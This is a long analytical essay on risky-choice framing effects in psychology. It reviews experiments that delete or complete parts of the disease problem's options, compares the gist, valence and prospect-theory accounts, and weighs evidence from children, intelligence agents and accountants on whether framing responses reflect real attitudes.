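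The valence account does less than the others to defend the reader's judgment. Someone who sees "200 people will be saved" as simply good overlooks 400 deaths she could easily work out. But she still needs some evaluation of life and death to see one outcome as good and the other as bad, so the account is compatible with a lasting attitude. It is also compatible with a shallower process, in which a person responds to pleasant words without caring much about the people they describe. Giuliani and colleagues describe a related proposal by Wallin and colleagues, who found that people's choices depended on how pleasant the words in one option seemed compared with those in the other.

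The training experiment gives some support to both valence and gist. Chick's participants knew what happened to the people whom the sure option left out, yet they still showed a framing effect. In Mandel's experiment, the effect disappeared when the descriptions of both options were complete. If only beliefs about the missing people mattered, knowing their fate should have removed the effect just as reading about it did. The comparison is only suggestive because it is between separate experiments with different participants, but it suggests that the effect depends on what a description mentions and not just on what readers believe.

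Reyna and Brainerd found in 1991 that people did not simply choose the option with the positive description, which is the clearest evidence against the valence account. But DeKay's much larger comparison of the theories favours valence, so the 1991 result may not hold in general.

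## Experiments that delete or complete parts of the options

The gist, valence and prospect-theory accounts all explain the usual answers to the disease problem, so researchers have changed the problem to tell them apart. In a deletion test, they remove part of an option's description, usually part of the gamble, and check whether the framing effect vanishes or grows. The gamble's zero part is the chance that nobody will be saved or that nobody will die, and its nonzero part is the chance that all 600 will be saved or that all 600 will die. Researchers can also complete the sure option by stating what happens to the people it doesn't mention.

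| Description | Survival version | Death version |
|---|---|---|
| Zero part deleted | 200 saved, or a 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 400 die, or a 2/3 chance that 600 die |
| Nonzero part deleted | 200 saved, or a 2/3 chance that nobody is saved | 400 die, or a 1/3 chance that nobody dies |
| Both options complete | 200 saved and 400 not saved, or the whole gamble | 400 die and 200 do not die, or the whole gamble |

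(Reyna's 2012 table of these wordings misprints the chance that nobody dies as 2/3. It must be 1/3, the same as the chance that everyone is saved.)

Four imaginary respondents would react to these changes as follows.

| Respondent | Zero part deleted | Nonzero part deleted | Both options complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Prospect-theory valuer | Usual effect | Usual effect or larger | Usual effect, if "saved" and "die" set the reference point |
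| Gist valuer | No effect | Larger effect | No effect |
| Follower of word polarity | No effect | Larger effect | No effect |

The guesser tosses a fair coin whatever she reads.

A prospect-theory valuer gives an outcome of zero a value of zero, so deleting the zero part of the gamble changes nothing. By the 1992 formulas, she still values the sure option at 106 and the gamble at 94 in the survival version, and at −439 and −353 in the death version. If the nonzero part is deleted instead, her choice depends on whether she infers the missing part. If she does, these values stay the same. If she takes the text literally, the gamble is worth 0, which is much worse than 106 and much better than −439, so the framing effect grows.

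Prospect theory has no rule for how people interpret a complete description such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". If the word "saved" leads a reader to take 600 deaths as the reference point, the 400 add nothing and the usual framing effect remains. If she sees a gain of 200 and a loss of 400 in both the "saved" and "die" versions, the effect disappears.

The gist valuer's preference depends on a contrast between some and none. Deleting the zero part of the gamble removes that contrast, because both options then save some people in the gain version and let some people die in the loss version, so she has no reason to switch. Deleting the nonzero part leaves little except the contrast, so her preference should be stronger. Complete descriptions give her reasons for and against the sure option, because it saves some people and fails to save others.

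The last respondent is based on *Evaluative polarity words in risky choice framing* (Wallin, Paradis and Katsikopoulos, 2016), which argues that the positive or negative tone of the words matters more than reference points. She must at least notice negation, because both options in the survival version contain the word "saved". To her, "nobody will be saved" is negative and "nobody will die" is positive. If she also prefers good to mixed and mixed to bad, as in the explicated valence account, her row of the table is identical to the gist valuer's. These tests can therefore separate gist from guessing and from prospect theory, but not from polarity.

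### Deleting parts of the gamble

Reyna and Brainerd introduced these tests in 1991. They found little or no framing effect when they removed the zero part, and a larger effect than usual when they removed the nonzero part.

In 2010, Kühberger and Tanner repeated the test with 558 people from the United States, Germany and other parts of Europe. Each participant chose between a sure option and a gamble in four environmental problems, including contaminated drinking water and a disease that was killing fish. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), Zhou, Liu and colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,119 people in China. The table shows how often participants in each study chose the gamble.

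| Description | 2010, gain version | 2010, loss version | China, gain version | China, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Zero part deleted | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Nonzero part deleted | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

Without the zero part, participants split about evenly between the options. But similar people, randomly assigned to read about the same drinking water and the same fish, had clear preferences when the description included a chance of "none". An even split can therefore mean either that people have no attitude or that the description gives them no reason to prefer one option.

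The results count against prospect theory, which implies that the zero part shouldn't matter. A defender could reply that readers did not know what would happen if the gamble failed. "A 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved" leaves out the outcome in the other two-thirds of cases, and a reader might assume that a few people would survive even then. By the 1992 formulas, about 28 survivors would make the gamble as good as the sure option. In the death version, the reader would have to assume about 160 deaths in the third of cases the text omits. These are not absurd guesses, so ambiguity could have hidden an effect that prospect theory predicts.

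Reyna and Brainerd addressed this by having participants read the deleted information as background before they reached the options, as Reyna, Müller and Edelson (2023) explain in *Critical tests of fuzzy trace theory in brain and behavior*. Participants therefore had all the facts, and the results followed the same pattern. This control matters because the problems that Zhou and colleagues used did not supply the missing information. The result suggests that people's choices depend on what the options bring to their attention, even when they know the rest.

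#### Changing the odds and the averages

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the pattern depends on the gamble's chance of success. The 892 participants considered gambles with a 25%, 47% or 72% chance. Deleting the zero part removed the framing effect at all three levels, and deleting the nonzero part produced the largest effect.

In a third experiment, with 906 people, there were 32, 40 or 48 sick children. The sure option always protected the health of 10 children, and the gamble had a 25% chance of protecting every sick child, so it protected 8, 10 or 12 on average. In the gain version, the 1992 formulas give the sure option a value of 7.6 and the gamble a value of 6.1 with 32 sick children and 8.8 with 48, so people should prefer the sure option with 32 and the gamble with 48. With the standard description, however, the share who gambled rose only from 44% to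 50%. In the loss version, it was 70% with either number of children.

Zhou and colleagues take this as support for gist, and it suggests that people paid little attention to averages. But it also counts against the voting model, which gives averages a vote. With the zero part deleted, that vote would be the only one left. At the usual weight of 0.6, the share choosing the gamble should have risen from 35% to 65% as the number of sick children went from 32 to 48. It rose only from 56% to 60% in the gain version and from 57% to 58% in the loss version. Each participant saw all three numbers and may have wanted to answer consistently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference from the prediction.

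The voting model better predicts how much the framing effect grows. Without the nonzero part, the sure option in the survival version gets two votes, because some saved is better than none saved and more people saved for certain is better than fewer. Two votes should double the usual total weight. When Broniatowski and Reyna averaged several studies, the fitted weight was 0.6 for the standard problem and 1.2 with the nonzero part deleted. A weight of 1.2 implies that 23% of people will gamble in the gain version and 77% in the loss version. Kühberger and Tanner found 23% and 78%, but their experiment was among those Broniatowski and Reyna used to estimate the weights.

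### Making both versions mention the same facts

The two versions of the standard disease problem differ both in wording ("saved" or "die") and in whether the sure option mentions the survivors or the dead. The deletion tests have the same weakness, because deleting the zero part of the gamble (that no one is saved, or that no one dies) leaves only good outcomes in the survival version and only bad outcomes in the death version.

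DeKay and Dou (2024) separated these differences in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. An option's description can include its good part, its bad part or both, so three descriptions of the sure option and three of the gamble give nine combinations. They wrote each combination in gain words and in loss words, which made 18 versions of each problem and 81 ways to compare a gain version with a loss version. In nine of these comparisons, the two versions mention the same facts, for example "200 people will be saved" and "200 people will not die". Dou and DeKay (2019) wrote in *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?* that an influential review by Broniatowski and Reyna had covered only seven of the 81.

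DeKay and Dou tested all 18 versions on 906 people online and 521 students. DeKay then repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. He recruited them to match the census on gender, race, region and income, but people over 60 and people without a college education were underrepresented. Each participant saw one of the 18 versions and made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay also varied which option came first, because the earlier experiment had always listed the sure option first, which can enlarge the effect.

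| Description | Chose the gamble, gain version | Chose the gamble, loss version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Zero part deleted | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 |
| Nonzero part deleted | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |

The first three rows confirm the older results. The small reversal without the zero part could easily be chance, since each group had about 63 people. Without the nonzero part, the gap corresponds to a weight of about 1.8 in the voting model, more than three times the 0.53 for the standard problem in the same experiment. The doubling in the earlier studies therefore doesn't seem to be a general rule.

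DeKay even reversed the framing effect by changing which outcomes the options mentioned. In one gain version, the sure option mentioned only the people who would not be saved, and the gamble mentioned only the chance that everyone would be saved. People chose the gamble 62.0% of the time. In the corresponding loss version, the sure option mentioned only the people who would not die, and the gamble mentioned only the chance that everyone would die. People chose that gamble 20.7% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that loss words simply make people take risks. Participants responded to the outcome each sentence described, taking the word "not" into account.

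### The effect that remains when nothing is missing

The last row of DeKay's table matters most for the argument about attitudes. Both options in that row are complete, so readers of either version cannot be guessing about the people an option fails to mention. Most versions of the gist and valence accounts predict no framing effect here, but there was a statistically significant gap of 9.9 points.

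Several earlier studies, including one by Mandel, had found no effect with complete descriptions. DeKay suggests that they may have been too small, since they typically had fewer than 100 participants in this condition. This is very plausible, because if 50 people read each version and made one choice each, researchers would detect a gap of 10 percentage points only about one time in five. DeKay had 477 people making four choices each, and the effect was significant in three of the four scenarios. DeKay and Dou had already found the effect in 2024, but with only 97 people.

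A general difference between gain and loss words also appeared elsewhere. Seven of the nine comparisons in which both versions gave the same facts showed a significant framing effect. For instance, 36.7% of participants gambled when the choice was between saving 200 people and a chance of saving everyone, compared with 52.2% when it was between 200 people not dying and a chance that nobody would die.

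Prospect theory doesn't fully account for the gap with complete descriptions either. If the words "saved" and "die" set the reference point, the theory predicts an effect of the usual size, but this one was less than half as large. One could combine the theories by attributing most of the standard effect to gist and the rest to reference points, but DeKay found a simpler explanation.

#### The rescaled valence model

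DeKay and Dou's original model gives a description a valence of +1 if it mentions only the good part, −1 if it mentions only the bad part and 0 if it mentions both. The gamble's predicted attractiveness is its valence minus the sure option's. In the standard problem, this is 0 − 1 = −1 in the gain version and 0 − (−1) = +1 in the loss version. With complete descriptions, it is 0 in both versions, so the model predicts no framing effect.

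The model treats "400 people will not be saved" as just as bad as "no people will be saved". Kühberger and Tanner had remarked that this seems wrong, since it is surely better if some people are not saved than if nobody is. In the same way, "200 people will not die" seems less good than "nobody will die". DeKay therefore made these negations in the sure option less extreme. If V is the sure option's original valence, its new valence is

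V′ = fV + (1 − f) in the gain version, and V′ = fV − (1 − f) in the loss version.

A factor *f* of 1 gives the original model. The best fit was about 0.61, which produces these valences for the sure option:

| The sure option mentions | Original valence | Rescaled, gain version | Rescaled, loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the good part | +1 | +1 | +0.23 |
| Both parts | 0 | +0.39 | −0.39 |
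| Only the bad part | −1 | −0.23 | −1 |

The gamble's valence stays the same, because its bad or good part is a plain "none" rather than a negation of this kind. With complete descriptions, the gamble's advantage is now 0 − 0.39 = −0.39 in the gain version and +0.39 in the loss version. The framing effect should therefore be 39% of its standard size. The actual effect was about 45% of the standard size on the scale of the voting model's weights.

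"200 will be saved and 400 will not be saved" is slightly positive overall, because "saved" is strongly positive and "not saved" is only weakly negative. "400 will die and 200 will not die" is slightly negative for the same reason: "die" is stronger than "not die". In both cases the reader knows what happens to all 600 people, but the good and bad parts don't have equal weight.

The rescaled model fitted better than every version of the gist account that DeKay tested. He compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, so lower scores are better. Without a separate term for gain or loss wording, the rescaled model scored 7,527 and the best gist version 7,581. Adding that term made almost no difference to the rescaled model, but all the other models needed it. With the term, one version of the lower-bound account scored about as well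 as the rescaled model, but it could not explain why the term was necessary.

There are reasons for caution. DeKay had not preregistered the rescaled model, and he estimated *f* from the same choices that the model was supposed to explain, using a method that left out any general effect of gain or loss wording. It is therefore not very surprising that little of that effect was left over. He also tested the factor of 0.61 on the two samples from 2024, and the model again beat the gist versions and removed the leftover effect. This makes a fluke unlikely, but he already knew about the leftover effect in those samples when he devised the model.

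The model also predicts an effect of the same underlying size in all nine matched comparisons. The observed gaps ranged from 2 to 20 percentage points, but most of the groups were too small to show whether the gaps really differed. A more convincing test would be to have one group rate how bad "400 people will not be saved" sounds, derive the factor from those ratings and use it to predict another group's choices. Researchers could also put the negation in the gamble, as in "a 2/3 probability that 600 people will not be saved", where DeKay notes it might work differently.

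### Gist or the tone of the words

Even the best-fitting version of fuzzy-trace theory, which ranks saving nobody below not saving some people, cannot explain the gap between frames when the options are described completely, because its comparisons still cancel out. People seem to respond to how good or bad a description is by degrees, not just to the categories "some" and "none", and DeKay recommends that both the gist and the valence accounts incorporate such degrees.

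Wallin and colleagues had already done so. They describe their account as similar to fuzzy-trace theory, except that the strength of a word's polarity directly affects choice. If "not saved" is a weaker negative than "die", their account can explain the remaining gap without referring to quantities.

Some evidence counts against this account, however. Reyna reports that framing effects disappear when researchers tell people that whatever they choose will happen many times over. The wording of the options is the same, so a person who followed only polarity should still switch choices when the frame changes. But over many repetitions the gamble is almost certain to save some people, which removes the contrast between some and none. Prospect theory could also explain this, because luck evens out and the two options become nearly the same. On either explanation, people would have to be thinking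 about what will happen and not just how the options sound.

If people apply a value to the gist, the framing effect should be larger when they care more about what is at stake. In Zhou and colleagues' standard problems, the gap between the versions was 31 points for contaminated drinking water and 15 for an endangered forest. With the nonzero part deleted, however, the gaps were nearly equal, at 48 and 46 points. Nobody measured how much the participants cared about water or forests, though doing so would be easy and useful.

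The deletion tests are compatible with the view that people have no attitude and take their preference from the wording, but only if the wording affects them through a fairly specific rule. People favour whichever option's description is better on balance, they take account of negation, and they apply the rule to diseases, droughts, investments and wildfires. Following this rule requires some evaluation of life and death, though not necessarily a deep one.

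People may also respond to framing for different reasons. DeKay warns against assuming that a pattern across groups holds for each individual, and his percentages would look much the same if some people had weighed the gist while others had reacted to the tone. Kühberger describes a 2023 study by Huizenga and colleagues that tested formal models of four explanations of framing against each other. A hybrid that combined ideas from several of them best described most participants.

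## Whether framing effects grow with age and expertise

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that framing effects can grow with age and expertise. If people responded to wording because they had no view of the options or did not understand them, the effects should shrink as people learn more. Edelson and Reyna (2021) explain in *How fuzzy-trace theory predicts development of risky decision making* that people get better at representing both exact details and gist between childhood and young adulthood, but rely more on gist as they grow up or gain experience in a field. Adults should therefore show larger framing effects than children, and experts may show larger ones than beginners.

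Psychologists call it a developmental reversal when adults are more biased than children. Edelson and Reyna give examples besides framing. Adults tend to give more to one child in need than to a group that includes the same child, while children give more to the group. Adults are also more likely than children to remember things that fit the gist of an event but never happened.

### Children and adolescents

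In *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making* (1994), Reyna and Ellis gave framing problems to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders (roughly ages four, seven and ten). Reyna (2023) lists some problems of this kind in *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals*. In the gain version, the child chooses between a sure gain of 30 and a gamble, which is an even chance of 60, a one-in-three chance of 90 or a one-in-four chance of 120, depending on the problem. In the loss version, the child starts with the larger amount and either loses all but 30 of it for certain or gambles on losing everything or nothing. Every option leaves the child with 30 on average.

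The younger children responded to the differences between the amounts and showed no framing effect, while the older children showed the usual effect. This poses a problem for the argument that people who respond to framing have no attitude. If consistency were the test of a real preference, the younger children would have real preferences, but the older children and most adults would not. The older children seem more likely to have learned a new way of seeing the choice than to have lost their preferences.

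The loss version changed more than the wording, though. A child who receives 60 things and may have to give some back is in a different situation from a child who receives nothing at first. The people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment who imagined different bonuses were also in different situations. Older children might mind giving things up more than younger children do. The result is therefore weaker evidence that children become more sensitive to how equivalent options are worded than that they come to treat gains and losses differently.

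Adolescents seem to fall between children and adults. Edelson and Reyna recommend testing them with choices such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10, and $150 for certain or an even chance of $300. The gamble offers twice the sure amount in both problems, but the extra money at stake rises from $5 to $150. They cite a 2011 comparison with young adults in which adolescents preferred to gamble for gains only when the rewards were large. Someone who thought only in terms of some money or none would take the sure amount in both problems, so the adolescents apparently still paid attention to the quantities.

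Edelson and Reyna also rely on meta-analyses from 2015, which found that people become less willing to gamble from childhood to adulthood. This research mostly concerns gains, so it supports only half of the prediction. If people became more cautious about everything as they got older, they would gamble less both for gains and to avoid losses, and their framing effect would not necessarily grow.

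Other researchers are less sure about the trend. *The combined role of task, child's age and individual differences* calls the findings on children mixed. Perez, Spence and colleagues (2018) call the evidence on older adults equivocal in *Influential Cognitive Processes on Framing Biases in Aging*. Framing effects probably grow between early childhood and adulthood, at least in some tasks, but there is little reason to think they keep growing after that.

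### Comparing the theories across ages

In *Formal Models of Differential Framing Effects in Decision Making Under Risk* (2023), Huizenga and colleagues compared models of these changes based on prospect theory, fuzzy-trace theory and dual-process theory, along with a hybrid. According to dual-process theory, slower analytical thinking sometimes corrects people's quick intuitive responses, and framing effects are mistakes people make when they don't stop to think.

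In one problem, a participant starts with 30 and can either keep 6 for certain or gamble on a 20% chance of keeping everything and an 80% chance of losing everything. The loss version describes the sure option as losing 24. The starting amount is the same in both versions, so this is a cleaner test of wording than giving a child more to begin with in the loss version.

An earlier version of the task had a different flaw. Participants always started with the same amount, so the sure option paid more whenever the gamble offered a better chance of winning. Huizenga and colleagues kept the sure amount at 6 by lowering the starting amount to 15 when the chance was 40% and to 10 when it was 60%. This let them tell whether people were responding to the chance of winning or to the sure amount.

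The youngest groups gambled about equally often for gains and losses. The difference grew gradually with age, until adults gambled more often for losses. The hybrid model that best described most people combines gist with sensitivity to the chance of winning. Most people therefore seem to use both gist and some of the numbers, which fits the idea that adults can still compare quantities even though they show framing effects.

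Reyna welcomed these results but did not accept that the hybrid was a rival to her fuzzy-trace theory, since it borrows that theory's explanation of framing. She also pointed out that the hybrid's assumption about the chance of winning rests mainly on the data, and that earlier studies had found effects in opposite directions. In their reply, *Differential framing effects*, Huizenga and colleagues suggested 11 ways to investigate the questions she and Mandel had raised, and defended formal models as a way to make a theory's assumptions explicit.

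Reyna raises a more serious objection, that prospect theory does not explain why people's sensitivity to framing should change with age. If the theory's curved functions describe how people perceive quantities, a growing framing effect would mean that adults perceive quantities less accurately than children, which contradicts what psychologists know about how children learn numbers. A defender could answer that the curve describes how much people care about each additional unit, not how well they perceive it. What people care about may well change as they grow up, but the theory does not predict how.

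### Intelligence agents

The best-known evidence that framing effects grow with expertise comes from *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), in which Reyna, Chick, Corbin and Hsia compared intelligence agents with students. According to Jarrett (2013) in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*, the participants were 63 undergraduates, 54 college-educated adults and 36 people who worked in intelligence. Each considered 30 problems about saving human lives, with outcomes worded as gains or losses.

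The agents showed a larger framing effect than the students and were more confident in their choices. The college-educated adults, whom the researchers had selected to resemble the students, were in between. This third group makes the result more convincing, because if age were the whole explanation, these adults should have looked like the agents.

However, people were not randomly assigned to careers, so the agents may have differed from the students before they had any experience. The agent group was also small, and 16% of it was administrative staff, who may never have made the risky decisions that supposedly train an agent's intuition.

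The researchers also tested their explanation directly, using a manipulation derived from fuzzy-trace theory that made the students look as biased as the agents. This suggests that the students could respond to the same features of the problem but gave them less weight. However, deleting the nonzero part of a gamble enlarges the framing effect in nearly every group, so bringing students up to the agents' level doesn't prove that experience affected the agents in the same way.

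### Accountants

Agents are experts in security, not arithmetic, so a critic could say they were just bad with numbers. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) addressed this objection in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, which compared 259 certified public accountants with 648 college students. The accountants had practised for 11 years on average, had learned about expected value, and had passed a licensing examination that required calculation.

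Each participant answered one gain problem and one loss problem. One was the disease problem and the other was about business, so that they would be less likely to notice the connection. The instructions stressed that all the numbers were exact, which should have discouraged participants from reading "200" as "at least 200".

| Group | Chose the gamble, gain version | Chose the gamble, loss version | Gap in points |
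|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29.6% | 64.5% | 34.9 |
| Accountants | 42.4% | 78.3% | 35.9 |

The accountants took more risks in both versions, but the wording affected them about as much as it affected the students. In the voting model, the weights are 0.73 for students and 0.79 for accountants, while the risk term rises from −0.13 for students to 0.49 for accountants. The framing effect was slightly smaller in the business problem than in the disease problem, but this was true of both groups, so the accountants had no special advantage with the business problem.

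This is good evidence that training in numbers does not remove the framing effect, but not that expertise enlarges it. The two groups' framing effects differ by one point, with a standard error of about five points, so the accountants' true effect could be as much as 10 points larger than the students' or 8 points smaller. Reyna and colleagues consider the result consistent with fuzzy-trace theory because the experts still showed a robust effect. That is fair, but a theory compatible with both a larger effect among agents and an equal one among accountants is hard to test by comparing occupations. It needs a way to predict which kinds of experience will make people rely more on gist.

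#### Reflection

Participants also took the cognitive reflection test, which has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If framing effects come from careless intuition, people who solve more of these puzzles should show smaller effects.

| Puzzles solved | Students' gap in points | Accountants' gap in points |
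|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 38.2 | 30.3 |
| 2 | 35.5 | 56.3 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 24.9 |

Among students, the most reflective showed more than twice the framing effect of the least reflective, the opposite of what dual-process theory predicts. Among accountants, the effect did not change steadily with score. Those who solved all three puzzles showed the smallest effect, but it was still clearly different from zero. There were only about 45 to 80 accountants at each score, so we can't conclude much from the differences between scores.

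About a third of each group solved all three puzzles, compared with 17% of the people in 35 earlier studies. The students were therefore unusually reflective too, so comparing them with the accountants cannot show what reflection does. The researchers inferred the accountants' skill with numbers from their training and from earlier tests of other accountants, and did not measure it separately.

The participants' answers to Allais's two problems provide some direct evidence that they used the numbers. In the first problem, the gamble is worth $1.39 million on average and the sure option $1 million. About 55% of the accountants and 54% of the students took the gamble, compared with 42% and 30% in the gain version of the framing problems, where the averages are equal. In the second problem, where neither option is certain, 85% of the accountants and 90% of the students chose the riskier option.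 Both groups apparently took account of the averages but still gave extra weight to a sure gain.

Few participants thought they were guessing. On a scale from 1 (a guess) to 5 (a strong preference), ratings in the framing problems averaged 3.3 for the accountants and 3.1 for the students. People who chose differently in their two problems also tended to differ in the same direction. Among the accountants, 113 chose the sure option in the gain wording and the gamble in the loss wording, while 20 did the reverse. One problem was about disease and the other about business, so these people were not strictly contradicting themselves. But the researchers varied which subject went with which wording, so the difference in subject can't explain the imbalance.

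### People who are good with numbers or enjoy thinking

Other studies have found smaller framing effects among numerate people, meaning those who are good with numbers. In *Health numeracy in Japan*, respondents judged how risky an operation was from its survival rate and from its death rate. The wording made no significant difference to those with high numeracy scores. Those with low scores thought the operation was riskier when they saw the survival rate, although positive wording usually makes things sound better. Some of them may have misunderstood the figures. If so, ignorance can make people respond to wording, but not necessarily in the usual direction.

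*Education and Decision-Making* tested Chinese students with training in economics and finance. They showed no framing effect on one question, which the study attributes partly to their skill with numbers, but they showed a strong effect on another. *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* reports that numerate people can respond more to framing than less numerate people.

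Results are just as mixed for need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* lists four studies in which it was related to framing as expected and four in which it was not. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, a choice between cars produced a large framing effect, but values, need for cognition and numeracy together explained only about 2% of the differences between people.

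Some of the disagreement probably comes from how the experiments were designed. Mandel and Kapler describe a study by LeBoeuf and Shafir in which need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, made no difference when people saw only one version of a problem. When people saw both versions, those with a higher need for cognition were more likely to answer consistently. This fits Broniatowski and Reyna's explanation that such people notice that the versions match and reconcile their answers.

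The accountants' study supports this explanation. If people reconcile their answers, the effect should be smaller in the second problem they see. It was not smaller when one problem was about disease and the other about business. Order mattered a little for Allais's problems, which look more alike. In his first problem, 51% of people took the gamble when they saw it before the other problem, and 58% took it when they saw it after.

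However, reconciliation cannot explain every result. Mandel and Kapler describe another study in which each person saw only one version. People who enjoyed thinking and also rated themselves good at mathematics, or thought deeply about the problem, were less susceptible to framing, but enjoying thinking was not enough on its own. So careful thought can weaken the effect in at least some people who haven't been shown the other version, although they may have worked it out for themselves.

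### Expertise and habit

Ignorance is therefore a poor general explanation of framing effects. If it were a good one, the effects would be largest in young children and smallest in accountants and in students who are good at puzzles, but that is not what researchers have found.

Having no view is different from being ignorant, though. An accountant can understand every number in the disease problem and still have no opinion about which programme is better, so her expertise doesn't show that she had a preference beforehand.

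A larger framing effect among experts would not show that their choices express an attitude, because habits also strengthen with practice. Someone who has crossed British roads for many years looks right without thinking, and may do so even in France. The habit is predictable and feels correct, but it is not an opinion about traffic from the right. An intelligence agent could have learned to reject any option whose description begins with certain deaths. The agents' greater confidence doesn't settle whether their choices express an attitude, since a practised habit can also make people confident.

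A better test would keep the wording of the options but change what they achieve. Suppose the agents had to save the crew of a damaged ship, and knew that it would sink with everyone aboard unless at least 300 of the 600 crew survived the first night to repair it. Saving 200 for certain would then achieve nothing, so agents who valued the lives would switch to the gamble even in the gain version. Agents who only had a habit of choosing the certain rescue would be more likely to stick with it.

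## Whether a predictable pattern is enough for an attitude

Most people's answers to the disease problem are predictable, but so is a British pedestrian's habit of looking right. If the answers express an attitude and the habit doesn't, something besides predictability must distinguish them. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, make the most developed case that such answers do express attitudes. They accept that people often lack preferences in the economist's sense, which would rank the options in a single consistent order, but argue that people have attitudes instead.

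### Attitudes to representations

Kahneman and colleagues argue that the core of an attitude is a valuation, an automatic feeling that something is good or bad. People have these feelings about almost anything, including dolphins, abstract ideas and historical figures. They evaluate their mental representations of things rather than the things themselves. A shopper may therefore like meat described as "95% fat-free" better than meat described as containing 5% fat, although she can easily see that both descriptions fit the same meat. The descriptions produce different representations, which may not feel equally good to her.

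If this is right, we should expect framing effects from people who have attitudes. The argument that framing effects show a lack of attitudes would then fail at its first premise, that someone with an attitude responds the same way to equivalent descriptions.

In one survey, respondents read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds drown in uncovered oil ponds each year, and said how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. The average amounts were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people imagined one exhausted bird soaked in oil and responded to that image regardless of the number. The respondents apparently cared about drowning birds, but we can learn very little from their answers about how much they valued saving 200,000 of them.

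A feeling can also be too brief and shallow to count as an attitude in the sense used here, which requires a lasting state. Kahneman describes an experiment in which people moved a lever as soon as a word appeared on a screen. They were relatively quick to pull the lever towards them for words like "love" and to push it away for words like "vomit", even though the task didn't depend on what the words meant. Readers might react to "saved" and "die" in the same way. To show that they have attitudes, we need evidence of something more stable behind their reactions.

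#### The shared part of different answers

Kahneman and colleagues look for this stability by comparing different ways of answering. They treat each answer as a sum:

X = A + S + e.

X is the answer, such as a rating or an amount of money. A is the person's valuation of the object, which is common to all her answers about it. S is whatever is specific to one kind of answer, and e is random error.

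Their research on lawsuits illustrates S. People read about firms whose products had injured someone. When the injury was worse, people wanted to punish the firm more severely and make it pay more, but they did not find its behaviour more outrageous. When the firm was larger, they made it pay more, but they did not feel more outrage or want to punish it more severely. This makes sense, because a payment that would ruin a small firm might hardly affect a large one.

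The best evidence for A comes from a study of 37 public issues, such as the threat pollution poses to the peregrine falcon. The participants were 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco. Some said how much they would pay towards a solution, and others rated their political support for it, the importance of the problem or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The researchers ranked the issues by the average answer on each measure. Each pair of rankings had a correlation between 0.76 and 0.87.

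The measures agreed nearly as closely as their reliability allowed. The researchers estimated each ranking's reliability, meaning how closely it would match a ranking from a similar sample that used the same measure, at 0.85–0.90. A standard correction for this unreliability raises the correlations to about 0.87–0.99, which leaves little room for S.

However, these are correlations between group averages, and averaging removes most of the error. Suppose that S is zero and that, for one person, the variance of the error across issues is four times that of the shared valuation. That person's answers on two different measures would have a correlation of only 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging the answers of 100 people on each measure would reduce the error variance to a hundredth and raise the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.04), or 0.96. A group can therefore have a very stable ranking even if its members'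 answers are mostly noise.

Another study that Kahneman and colleagues cite partly answers this worry. In two sessions two weeks apart, 190 citizens evaluated five environmental issues, using rating scales in one session and amounts of money in the other. The median correlation between a person's ratings and her amounts was 0.51. That is much lower than the figures for groups, but respectable for two different kinds of answer given two weeks apart. Individuals seem to have valuations that last at least that long.

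Both studies show that people who read the same description evaluate it similarly on different measures. Neither study changed the wording of the issues, though, so they don't show how a different description would affect the valuation.

#### Where framing enters the equation

Wording could affect either A or S. If the sure option seems better when it is described as "200 people will be saved" than as "400 people will die", A has changed, and the difference should appear in ratings and payments as well as choices. If the wording affects only how people choose, S has changed, and the effect is closer to a quirk of choice tasks.

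The evidence suggests that wording affects both A and the process of choosing. Kühberger and Gradl found that wording changed how people rated the sure option on its own, which suggests a change in A. But in the 22 studies of willingness to pay, context had less influence on amounts of money than on choices. Market prices may explain that difference, so we can't conclude that the rest of the effect came only from the process of choosing.

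Context can also change a person's attitude to something. Kahneman and colleagues asked people to set punitive damages, payments meant to punish a firm, for a child's serious injury or for a business fraud. Among people who considered just one case, the median award was $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who considered both, it was $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud. The researchers infer that the comparison changed how outrageous each case felt. They conclude that there is no general "attitude order", but that researchers can still measure how much a person likes a particular description of something in a particular context.

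It is reasonable to keep the idea of an attitude by allowing that a person can have a separate attitude for every description and context. But then attributing an attitude to her may only restate each answer after she gives it.

### What a format-bound attitude must do

A format-bound attitude is a real attitude whose expression depends predictably on how its object is represented. To keep this definition from covering every bias, we can require that the attitude generalise to new cases, last over time, show up in several kinds of response and combine with the person's other attitudes.

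Someone who always picks whichever programme comes first on the page has a bias that applies to any pair of options and could last for years, so it easily passes two of the tests. But the bias wouldn't affect what she'd pay for a programme she saw on its own, and she would still pick the first programme if she learned that it was a fraud. The tests of other responses and other attitudes are therefore harder to pass.

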